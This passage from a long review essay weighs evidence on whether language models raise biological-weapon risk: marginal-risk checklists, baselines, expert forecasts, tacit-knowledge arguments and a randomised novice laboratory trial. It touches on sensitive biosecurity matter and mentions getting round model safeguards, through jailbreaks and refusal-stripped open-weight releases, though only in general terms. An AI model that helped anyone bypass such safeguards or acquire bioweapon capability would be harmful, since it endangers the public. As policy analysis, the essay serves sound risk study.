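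The forecast is also hard to refute, because Amodei predicted a substantial risk, which can be real even if no attack occurs, and only for a world without safeguards. Anthropic did install safeguards, though not everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company admitted in its August 2026 risk report that its classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where paid contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people could use those platforms. The investor site Webull reported that the company found no evidence of misuse and rated the risk from both known and new weapons as low. Righetti's model shows that high capability is compatible with low risk, because few people attempt an attack and safeguards stop some of them.

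### Who has checked

Some outsiders have seen more than the public. Gryphon did the 2023 testing and Deloitte graded the 2025 plans, both while working for Anthropic. Anthropic also says that it gives its full assessments to outside testers and that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested its models before release. But readers mostly learn what the testers found from Anthropic's own documents, so they still largely have to trust the company on the scores in the uplift trial and the judgement that the 2026 models have CB-1 capabilities.

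MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, a limited outside review of the CB-2 judgement posted on LessWrong in September 2026, examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1. The reviewers agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but thought such shallow tests would not be enough for stronger models and asked for third-party assessments. Anthropic also defines the CB-2 threshold itself, and revised it on 26 May 2026, shortly before judging that Mythos 5 fell short of it. The company said the new threshold tracked the danger more closely.

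METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has examined confidential evidence from Anthropic and published its findings. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The review covered AI systems automating research, not biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not use this power for the August report and should do so next time.

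## The Stanford and Princeton marginal-risk assessment

Anthropic compared its models with the tools people had in 2023, but a developer who chose a different baseline could get a different answer. In late 2023, a group of researchers, mostly at Stanford and Princeton, argued that the debate about open-weight models had gone wrong because people were calling the models dangerous without saying compared with what. The group first made this argument in a short brief for policymakers. Two months later, a longer paper turned the argument into a six-step checklist and used it to score seven earlier studies, including the Llama 2 exercise.

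### The brief of December 2023

In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues asked how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or older technologies such as search engines. They found little rigorous evidence either way for most kinds of misuse. They added that this lack of evidence does not mean the risk is zero, but that governments need better analysis before they act on it.

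Bommasani and colleagues begin their paragraph on biology by complaining that researchers who studied "dangerous" chatbot answers did not acknowledge that the same information is on Wikipedia and in publications of the US National Academies. This is a little unfair to the study they linked to, the MIT classroom exercise. Soice and colleagues plainly knew the material was public, since they wanted developers to remove published papers from the training data. The brief links to Wikipedia's article on influenza pandemics and a National Academies report on biodefence. An encyclopedia article about past pandemics is very different from the advice on equipment and suppliers that the students got. Bommasani and colleagues were right that nobody had compared the chatbots with the internet, but they had not done so either.

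The Stanford and Princeton researchers also argued that an attacker would still have to produce a pathogen in a laboratory and release it, so governments might do better to intervene at those later stages. As an example, they cited President Biden's executive order, which aimed to strengthen the checks that DNA sellers make on their customers.

The brief appeared a few weeks after Gopal and colleagues had proposed making developers liable for catastrophes, and it opposed that kind of law. It argued that a rule treating open and closed developers alike would burden open developers much more, because they cannot control what users do and often have less money. This is a good argument about fairness between companies, but its strength as an argument about safety depends on the size of the risk, which nobody had measured.

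The researchers also doubted that laws should focus on weights at all, since a hostile group could use published data and code to train its own model. This argument is less convincing for bioterrorism, because training a model like Llama 2 from scratch costs millions of dollars, and the 2023 warnings were mostly about people who could not spend nearly that much.

### Six steps, applied to the Llama 2 exercise

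The longer paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, came out in February 2024. It is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Kapoor and colleagues used the dispute over the Llama 2 exercise as an example of people in the debate talking past each other. One side pointed to the information about pathogens that people can get from an open model, and the other to the information already online.

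The checklist comes from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, how, and what defenses already exist. For each kind of misuse, the reviewers chose one earlier study and marked each step of the checklist as complete, partial or absent. For biology they chose the preprint by Gopal and colleagues, whose hackathon had no internet-only group.

1. Threat identification. The analyst should name the harm, the people who might cause it and the resources they have. Complete: Gopal and colleagues were clear that they feared untrained individuals obtaining a virus that could start a pandemic.
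2. Existing risk. How serious is the threat without open models? Absent: the preprint has no analysis of how a lone attacker or a terrorist group might proceed without one.
3. Existing defences. What already protects people, and how well does it work? Partial: Gopal and colleagues mentioned the shortage of information about viruses, the small number of researchers who could assemble an influenza virus, and people's immunity to historical strains. They did not mention controls on raw materials or on machines that make DNA, or ask how effective any defence is.
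4. Evidence of marginal risk. How much do open models add to what people can already do? Absent: the preprint compares the model neither with the internet nor with closed models whose safeguards users have got around.
5. Ease of defence. Could society adapt to the added risk? Absent: Gopal and colleagues proposed liability and insurance but gave no evidence that these would work, especially against well-resourced attackers.
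6. Uncertainty and assumptions. What does the conclusion take for granted? Absent: the preprint does not examine how future models would improve, whether further training could make current ones useful for new kinds of pandemic, or how far the internet alone would help an attacker.

The mark for marginal risk matters most, and it follows directly from the missing control group. The mark for ease of defence looks harsh. The reviewers gave Seger and colleagues' policy paper on cyberattacks some credit on this step for briefly discussing "bug bounties" (payments to people who report software flaws), though it did not analyse how much the bounties would help. Gopal and colleagues worked out an entire insurance scheme, also without evidence that it would work, and received no credit. The marks are judgements, and a reader could change one or two of them without affecting the result on marginal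 risk.

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The exception was a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Its researchers first measured a baseline, finding that less than 1 per cent of the material on certain online forums was photorealistic and computer-generated, and then considered what open models would change.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote that a study with an incomplete assessment may still be sound, but does not on its own show that open models increase the risk to society. They had not required the studies to compare open models with anything, so several of the researchers whose work they scored as incomplete had not set out to measure marginal risk. Because they scored one paper per subject, the result for biology rests on one paper, about a hackathon. They did not fill in the six steps for biology themselves, although a footnote cites the first two controlled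 studies, from RAND and OpenAI, as evidence that language models add little.

Five of the researchers were less careful in a blog post announcing the paper. In it, Kapoor and colleagues called the hackathon a "cautionary tale" and said that its main recommendation was "to essentially ban open foundation models". They quoted Gopal and colleagues' statement that it was necessary to stop weights from spreading, but left out the insurance scheme, which the marginal-risk paper's own appendix discusses. 1a3orn had overstated Seger and colleagues' proposal in much the same way.

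### Who wrote it

Of the 25 authors, at least seven worked for organisations that build, host or promote open models or open software. Joelle Pineau was at Meta, which had released Llama 2. Peter Cihon was at the code-sharing site GitHub, and Yacine Jernite was at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. The others were at EleutherAI, Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative. Most of the remaining authors were academics, and foundations and a Stanford grant funded the work. The paper lists these affiliations and funding sources, and notes that its views are not necessarily those of the authors' employers.

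Readers who thought 1a3orn's charge about Open Philanthropy was important should care about this too, and the same answer applies. The hackathon had no control group, regardless of Meta's interest in open models. Interests are more likely to affect which questions researchers ask, and the paper sets a much higher standard of evidence for the risks of open models than for their benefits.

None of the 16 organisations on the author list specialises in biosecurity. A commenter on the blog post asked whether the group included anyone with a background in risk analysis.

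### Where the same test found a serious risk

Kapoor and colleagues, some of them from Meta and Hugging Face, worked through all six steps of their checklist for two kinds of misuse. Although those affiliations might suggest a bias towards open models, they found that open models "pose considerable marginal risk at present" for one of the two, sexual images of real people made without their consent.

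Such images were an existing risk. People had been faking them with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 users of a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with cruder software. Open image models made things worse because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and a fine-tuned model, once shared, took far less skill to use than Photoshop. The developers of closed image models can block such requests fairly effectively, but anyone can get around the safeguards on an open model, and many open models run on a laptop or a phone. Victims had already come forward in several countries.

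The researchers judged the marginal risk low in the other case, software that finds security flaws in computer code. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders can use the new models too. The researchers gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of code with a known flaw, and both models found it, so withholding the open model would not have achieved much.

Evidence of harm is easier to gather for fake images than for biological weapons. A fake image is itself the harm, so researchers can count the images and interview the victims. A chatbot's answer about a virus is at most one ingredient of an attack, and such attacks are too rare to yield useful counts. If regulators insist on the same kind of evidence for pandemics, they will not get it until it is much too late, so they have to rely on trials and forecasts instead.

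A law written to prevent pandemics could miss harmful AI-generated images. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that proposals to license models by the amount of computing used in training would not cover image models, which need far less.

### How the baseline decides the answer

The largest forecast of this kind shows how much depends on the baseline. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

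Now suppose, purely for illustration, that closed models alone have already raised the yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.0 per cent. A company then publishes the weights of an equally good model, and the risk goes up to 1.5 per cent. Its marginal risk depends on the comparison:

| Baseline | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without language models | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
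| Closed models already in use | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| Closed models, plus an equally capable open model released earlier | 1.5% | 1.5% | None |

The last row changes the scenario slightly by supposing that someone else had already published a similar model. The new model and the danger after its release are the same in every row, but an opponent of the release would quote the first row and the company would quote the last.

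If an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, raising its annual probability by 0.5 percentage points adds at least 500 expected deaths a year.

The invented figure of 1.0 per cent also depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. Publishing the weights would add only 0.1 points if jailbreaks were so easy that closed models had already pushed the risk to 1.4 per cent, but 1.2 points if the safeguards were perfect. An open release therefore looks less harmful when closed models have weaker safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues saw this and warned analysts not to assume that a closed model is safe just because it is closed.

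The real forecast cannot be used to fill in the table, because its 1.5 per cent estimate does not separate open models from closed ones. It is also hard to interpret. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the specialists' answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold. But people who expected the result in the 2030s may have pictured it arriving with many other advances. If a model passes the test much earlier and without those advances, the test may be a poorer sign of danger than they thought.

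A later survey supports some caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 17 virologists, to predict the outcome of the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models before its results were released. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of novices with a language model to complete the main tasks, but about 5 per cent did. When 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Thirty did not change their estimate, and nine raised it.

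They were a different group answering a slightly different question, so the new figure does not replace the 1.5 per cent. In the first round, the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, so a half-point difference between two baselines is smaller than their disagreement. The definition of "human-caused" also included laboratory accidents, which a chatbot's advice to terrorists does not affect.

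### What the forecasters said about safeguards

The 2025 participants were fairly optimistic about safeguards. In a separate scenario, the institute asked them to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, close to its starting level, with safeguards at AI companies and a legal duty on firms that make DNA to check their customers and orders.

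The specialists' forecast that the danger could return almost to normal assumed that nobody may publish the weights of a leading model. The abstract describes the companies' part as "LLM safeguards", but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, these included a requirement that leading models have closed weights, as well as protection against jailbreaks. The result is therefore not a verdict in favour of ordinary safeguards on all models. The abstract also gives the rise to 1.5 per cent and then the fall to 0.4, which suggests a single sequence, although the fall started from 1.25.

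The 0.4 per cent figure doesn't show that closing the weights had most of the effect, because it covers both sets of measures together, and checks on DNA orders would hinder an attacker whatever model they used. This fits the brief's argument for intervening at the later stages.

### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues advised governments to consider further measures once research had reduced the uncertainty, and only if the marginal risk proved significant. Under this approach, developers could keep releasing models in the meantime. The researchers also wanted policymakers to justify any rule that would heavily burden open developers.

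This gives the benefit of the doubt to open release. That matters because no one is about to settle the question, and when a risk is hard to measure, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. NTIA wrote that quantifying marginal risks and benefits "is extremely difficult" even with perfect predictions of how models will perform, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

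*Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the burden of showing that a model is safe on developers. It proposes tiers of release, with openness depending on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure". The best argument for this is that a government can't reverse a mistaken release, though it can reverse a mistaken delay.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay in AI Frontiers, argues the opposite case. It criticises proposals in the US Congress under which only leading models "with low risk" could get a licence for open release. According to the essay, such laws would make it a crime to upload, or even download, an unlicensed model. It also argues that the harm from delay grows over time, because defenders, scientists and small companies can't use the model in the meantime. Finally, it argues that no test can prove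 a general-purpose model safe in every use, so strictly requiring proof could amount to a ban.

A middle position is that it makes sense for the developer to run the tests before release and publish them, without having to prove that nothing can go wrong, because only the developer has the weights at that point and can remove the refusals to test what the model does without them. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss. But according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the decision to release still rests solely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standard for what a test has to show. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals have since appeared.

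### What the checklist leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues listed several limitations, including that their checklist covers known threats but cannot account for "unknown unknowns", the misuses nobody has thought of yet. This is a bigger problem for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't withdraw an open model when an unexpected misuse appears.

The checklist also offers no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release, or to account for what would be lost by withholding a model, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release one. That is a reasonable limit for a tool that measures risk, but the paper also argues a position, and it examines the benefits less strictly than the risks. Kapoor and colleagues listed five benefits, including spreading power over AI more widely, helping science and reducing the market's dependence on a few companies, and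 noted qualifications to most of them. In their advice to competition regulators, they admitted that the size of the economic benefits is "largely undocumented".

The brief had described the benefits more confidently, calling them significant in its first lines. Its most impressive figure was a European Commission estimate that about €1 billion invested in open-source software had added between €65 billion and €95 billion to the European economy. That is evidence about software, and the brief itself says that open models are "not the same as" open-source software. Scoring the benefits the way the paper scored the hackathon, by asking what open models add to what closed ones already provide, would probably rate several as partial or absent too.

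A checklist can also show where organisations need to coordinate, but it cannot make them do so. Reducing the harm from fake images requires developers, social media companies and the sites that host fine-tuned models to act together. Biology has the same problem, because DNA companies and public health agencies are responsible for the relevant defences.

### Adoption, and the worry about small steps

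The idea of marginal risk spread quickly. NTIA cited the December 2023 brief when it asked for public comments, and based the analysis in its own report on the concept. By 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* included a definition of the term and noted that researchers often call studies that measure it "uplift studies".

AI companies also adopted the idea of marginal risk, but in a form that worried some of the people who study them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in their safety policies, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable protection,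 provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung, two of the brief's five authors, had also worked on the 2023 policy paper that 1a3orn criticised. In the brief, Williams and colleagues called marginal risk a sensible approach in general, and easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. But they objected to using competitors as the baseline. They pointed out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

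One of their reasons is that a company would have to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, which the company struggles to establish even for its own model. If it overrates the competitor's model or underrates that model's safeguards, it will wrongly conclude that it can relax its own precautions. Another reason is that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. For biological weapons, the company's reasoning is somewhat persuasive, because an attacker who already has one capable model without safeguards gains little from a second one just like it.

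The greater worry, which Wallace and colleagues had raised about their own release of gpt-oss, is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.3 per cent and each new open model adds 0.1 percentage points. Each release adds little risk compared with the one before, but after twelve releases the risk is 1.5 per cent. Writers on the subject call this the "boiling frog" problem. If regulators had decided at the start to allow a total increase of no more than 0.5 points, the sixth release would have exceeded the limit.

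Open models already come close to this pattern. gpt-oss added very little compared with the other models of its time, but a comparison with 2023 models would have looked very different. On a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, the best models, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

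This objection rules out using the latest competitor as the only baseline, but it doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues, who allowed any relevant baseline, including hypothetical ones. However, they did not say which baseline should govern a decision to release, and a company left to choose will tend to pick the one that suits it. As a remedy, the *International AI Safety Report* proposed setting a tolerable level of risk before comparing models. Anthropic's use of 2023 as a permanent baseline has a similar effect.

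Fixed baselines also have a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, noted that they are consistent and clear but could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Meta seems to have moved some way towards the stricter approach. Its February 2025 policy applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which excluded any model if another could do the same. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* applies to models that would "substantially contribute" to one, even if others would as well.

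The fullest attempt to combine marginal risk with a fixed limit comes from China, where many of the leading open models are made. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. The framework still compares a model with existing tools and closed models, and uses the result to decide how much testing its release needs. An open model that surpasses the best closed ones would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well behind them would need only light checks. They also wanted developers to test the most dangerous version someone could make from the weights, not just the published model.

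The Stanford and Princeton researchers accepted that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and asked developers to periodically review whether to change the limit. They also treated release as a matter of degree. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered it as a service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

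Tse and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They thought these should be stricter than the thresholds for closed models and should depend on factors including who could use the weights and how well a society could withstand an attack. They recommended weighing these factors in one overall judgement rather than testing each separately. Two developers following the same framework could therefore disagree about whether to publish the same model.

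## Whether information is the main obstacle

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much an open-weight model adds to the information people can already find. Other critics thought this question mattered less than it seemed, because a novice who knew everything a chatbot could explain would still fail to make a weapon. If they are right, warnings about chatbots do not meet 1a3orn's Blocker Principle, which requires a lack of information to be a significant obstacle to making one.

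Three versions of the argument that information is not enough to make a biological weapon appeared between September 2023 and September 2024. They differ on which part of the process is hardest.

### Four combinations of user and tool

In a December 2023 explainer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Batalis sorted the danger by the attacker's training and the kind of AI used. The analysis covers only tools available in autumn 2023.

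| Attacker | Without AI | With a chatbot | With a biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no scientific training | Can find information on known pathogens and toxins, but may fail at the practical work | Gathers information more easily and perhaps faster | Unlikely to use the tool successfully |
| Trained scientist | Can produce known agents and modify them | Does routine tasks faster, with no fundamental change in ability | Could design more harmful agents, or ones that evade detection |

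To support the entries for novices, Batalis listed where beginners learn biology: advanced high-school courses, the student genetic engineering competition iGEM, job training for drug manufacturing, and free online material. Batalis recorded whether each one teaches only theory or also gives practice in the technique, and concluded that the barrier to scientific information "is not high, even for beginners", but that producing an agent also takes hands-on experience, which some of these sources don't provide.

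Batalis's explainer gives good evidence that a beginner can study biology without a chatbot, but weaker evidence that laboratory work would stop a beginner, because several of its sources teach laboratory work. For example, more than 75,000 people had taken part in iGEM, whose teams build and test living systems. Batalis's first conclusion was that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI. The explainer mainly shows that chatbots were not the only source of risk.

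Batalis thought it unclear whether chatbots gave novices any advantage over an internet search, and also raised the possibility that people who had assumed biological weapons were beyond them might try to make one simply because they believe a chatbot makes it easy. No trial of chatbots has measured whether this happens.

### Testing whether an agent spreads

Montague (2023), a researcher at Johns Hopkins University and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in the preprint *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that the main difficulty in carrying out an attack comes after the laboratory work. He was responding to *Who Should We Fear More* by Sandberg and Nelson (2020). By his account, they had argued that disgruntled students and amateur biologists are each a small threat but together make up most of the danger, because cheap biotechnology has created so many of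 them. They had added that this could be wrong if one step toward an attack were much harder than the others, and Montague believed he had found that step.

Montague's argument is about catastrophes on the scale of a pandemic. He reasoned that to cause one, an agent has to spread by itself and be new enough that doctors and governments don't know how to respond. But nobody can work out from an agent's genes how it will spread. The virus that causes covid has about 25 genes and the people it infects have about 27,000, and its spread also depended on human behaviour such as wearing masks. Montague compared the problem to solving Y = X + 7 with no other information. He argued that even a superintelligent AI could not predict the spread, because it would lack the necessary data about the world.

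A developer would therefore have to test how the agent spreads, in the real environment or a close imitation of it, and test again after every design change, since any change could alter the result. Montague concluded that only a well-funded organisation could afford this. He thought governments mostly avoid biological weapons because there are easier ways to wage war, which leaves groups like Aum Shinrikyo as the most likely developers.

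Montague argued that if a terrorist released an agent without testing it, the agent would probably either be too similar to a known one to count as new or fail to spread at all.

He estimated that testing for spread is "tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder" than the earlier steps. The paper contains no measurement to support these figures, which differ by a factor of about a thousand. His reasoning about missing data is more convincing, and if it is right, a better chatbot cannot remove the main obstacle to a new kind of pandemic.

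It is much less relevant to the viruses in the 2023 exercises. The people in the Llama 2 hackathon were asking about the 1918 influenza virus, which is already known to spread. Montague argues that in such cases the world knows how to fight the disease. He called smallpox the main exception to his rule that attackers get known agents from nature, but thought governments would recognise a new outbreak at once and probably contain it. Biological evidence cannot settle this prediction about governments, and even an outbreak they contained could kill many people first.

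Open Philanthropy helped fund Montague's paper, so its grants supported arguments both for and against worrying about novices. Montague thanked Kevin Esvelt, who led the two SecureBio exercises, for "numerous stimulating and cordial disagreements".

### The record of past weapons programmes

Lentzos and colleagues drew on history in a September 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They pointed out that terrorists have rarely used biological weapons, and that their attacks were basic, such as a cult's poisoning of salad bars with salmonella. They argued that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if the weapons were as simple to develop as the headlines suggested.

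They explained this by noting that the metals in a nuclear weapon behave predictably, whereas living organisms evolve and are sensitive to how people handle them. Bioweapons developers therefore learn by long trial and error at every stage. Lentzos and colleagues concluded that, except for some relatively simple agents, the skill to handle pathogens is a greater barrier than getting hold of them.

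The historical record shows that money and scientific staff are not enough. It is less useful for measuring the barrier, because attacks could also be rare because few people wanted to carry one out, as Montague thought was true of governments. The record also predates useful chatbots. The article cited a July 2023 assessment of AI's abilities in which British intelligence experts compared it to an extremely junior analyst. That assessment was more than a year old when the article came out, and models have improved greatly since.

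The three versions conflict on whether the early steps are still hard. Montague thought that advances in biology had made them much easier, which had exposed the difficulty of the later ones. Lentzos and her co-authors thought that practical skill was still a steep barrier throughout. If Montague is right, a chatbot that taught novices excellent laboratory technique would barely change the risk of a new pandemic agent, whereas if Lentzos and her co-authors are right, it would remove one of the main barriers that have protected people so far.

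They also recommend different defences. Batalis wanted several layers of protection, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Montague expected these checks to achieve little, because any organisation able to test for spread could easily get around them. He wanted intelligence agencies to look instead for the large, expensive testing programme. His advice makes sense only if small groups are harmless, so a government unsure of this should keep the checks.

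### How much skill a novice can learn

The opposing case starts with what people mean by tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, complained that critics use the term for everything from holding a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They arranged the skills by how long they take to learn:

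- Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one.
- Following a procedure correctly and recognising common problems take weeks to months.
- Adapting a procedure to new equipment or conditions takes months to years.
- Working out the cause of an undocumented failure takes years.

Jia and colleagues accepted that the last of these is a real barrier but argued that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills. They noted that 7,500 students compete in iGEM each year and that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

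These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, and the list suggests that supervision makes a large difference. Whether basic skills are enough depends on what the attacker is trying to make, and Lentzos and colleagues had also allowed for simple agents. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the danger comes from those simple agents.

A chatbot might replace some of the supervision by answering questions that come up during laboratory work, as a co-author of the Llama 2 paper had argued. If skill comes from trial and error, as Lentzos and colleagues believe, a tutor who explains each error could shorten the process. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, people cannot learn from a textbook alone how to tell why a virology experiment failed and fix the problem. But the same article reports that the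 latest models, without human help, scored 55 to 61 per cent on SecureBio's written test of virology troubleshooting, against an average of 22 per cent for expert virologists.

In the MIT exercise, the chatbots suggested that anyone without laboratory skills could pay someone else to do the work. A person who does this needs less technique, but has to describe the job to a stranger, who may become suspicious. The buyer also may not be able to tell whether the result is what they ordered, and companies that check their customers make outsourcing harder. The option of outsourcing is a reason to doubt that a lack of skill protects the public, but nobody in this debate has measured how often it would work, so it is unclear how many people could get around the problem this way.

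### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on the practical barrier comes from a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues described it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

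The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological subject. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

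The tasks imitated the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, then had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure genetic material. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

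The models ran without safety classifiers, so in this respect the participants were more like someone using an open-weight model than an ordinary customer of a closed model.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

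About 69 per cent of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the control group, and they finished about six days sooner. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, even though the test looked only for an improvement. It met the standard when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because the people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random sample.

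The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, but not to have helped many more of them finish.

Participants who had the models became less impressed with them over the weeks, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot. This fits the idea that people learn manual skills best by watching someone, although terrorists can watch public videos too. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

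### What nine successes can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If three more people with models had succeeded, that group's completion rate would have been 9.1 per cent, about 1.4 times the other group's 6.6 per cent.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, about 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the group with models, and chose the number of participants to detect a gap of that size. Given the control group's actual success rate of 6.6 per cent, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling of the odds would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent.

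The main result is weak evidence that the models were useless and no evidence that they made people more dangerous. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

After seeing that so few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that the models help at all at about 85 per cent.

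If 20 out of 100 novices can do a task with only the internet, the central estimate is that 28 could do it with an AI model from mid-2025. The interval runs from about 15, which would mean the model hindered them, to about 52. A modest benefit is most likely, but no benefit is quite possible. A fivefold or tenfold benefit would be very surprising.

The small gains did not appear to multiply from one task to the next. For completing the whole core sequence, the same method gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. In a risk model by Righetti, who was also a senior author on the trial, AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus from 1 to 11 per cent. The trial doesn't refute that elevenfold gain, because the scenario describes better AI and more educated users, but its novices gained far less from the models they used.

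The upper limit applies only to the conditions of the trial. A real project would be harder in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to join the steps together. It could be easier in others, because a determined person could spend more than 156 hours, study at home and ask other people for help, all of which the rules prohibited. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

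### Bad advice or clumsy hands

These results differ greatly from those of written tests. Zhang and colleagues had found that models of about the same age greatly improved novices' performance on computer tasks. Many readers took the difference as proof of the tacit knowledge barrier, but researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts and notebooks and found that the explanation was more complicated.

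Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set and a method for joining them, choices that can be made at a desk. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those as having asked for the right ones. But many had asked for both right and wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

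By the new count, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. So about half of the people who began this task had plans that would have failed however well they carried them out.

Rodriguez and colleagues calculated from this that the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent for the full group of 60. The higher figure probably overstates the average novice's chances, because people who make good choices at the desk may also be more careful at the bench. The researchers acknowledged that the others might have failed at the bench anyway.

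Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. This forecast is reasonable, but better advice helps novices finish the work only if they understand and follow it, and Zhang's participants often overruled good answers. SecureBio also has a stake in the question, having warned about chatbots and biology since 2023.

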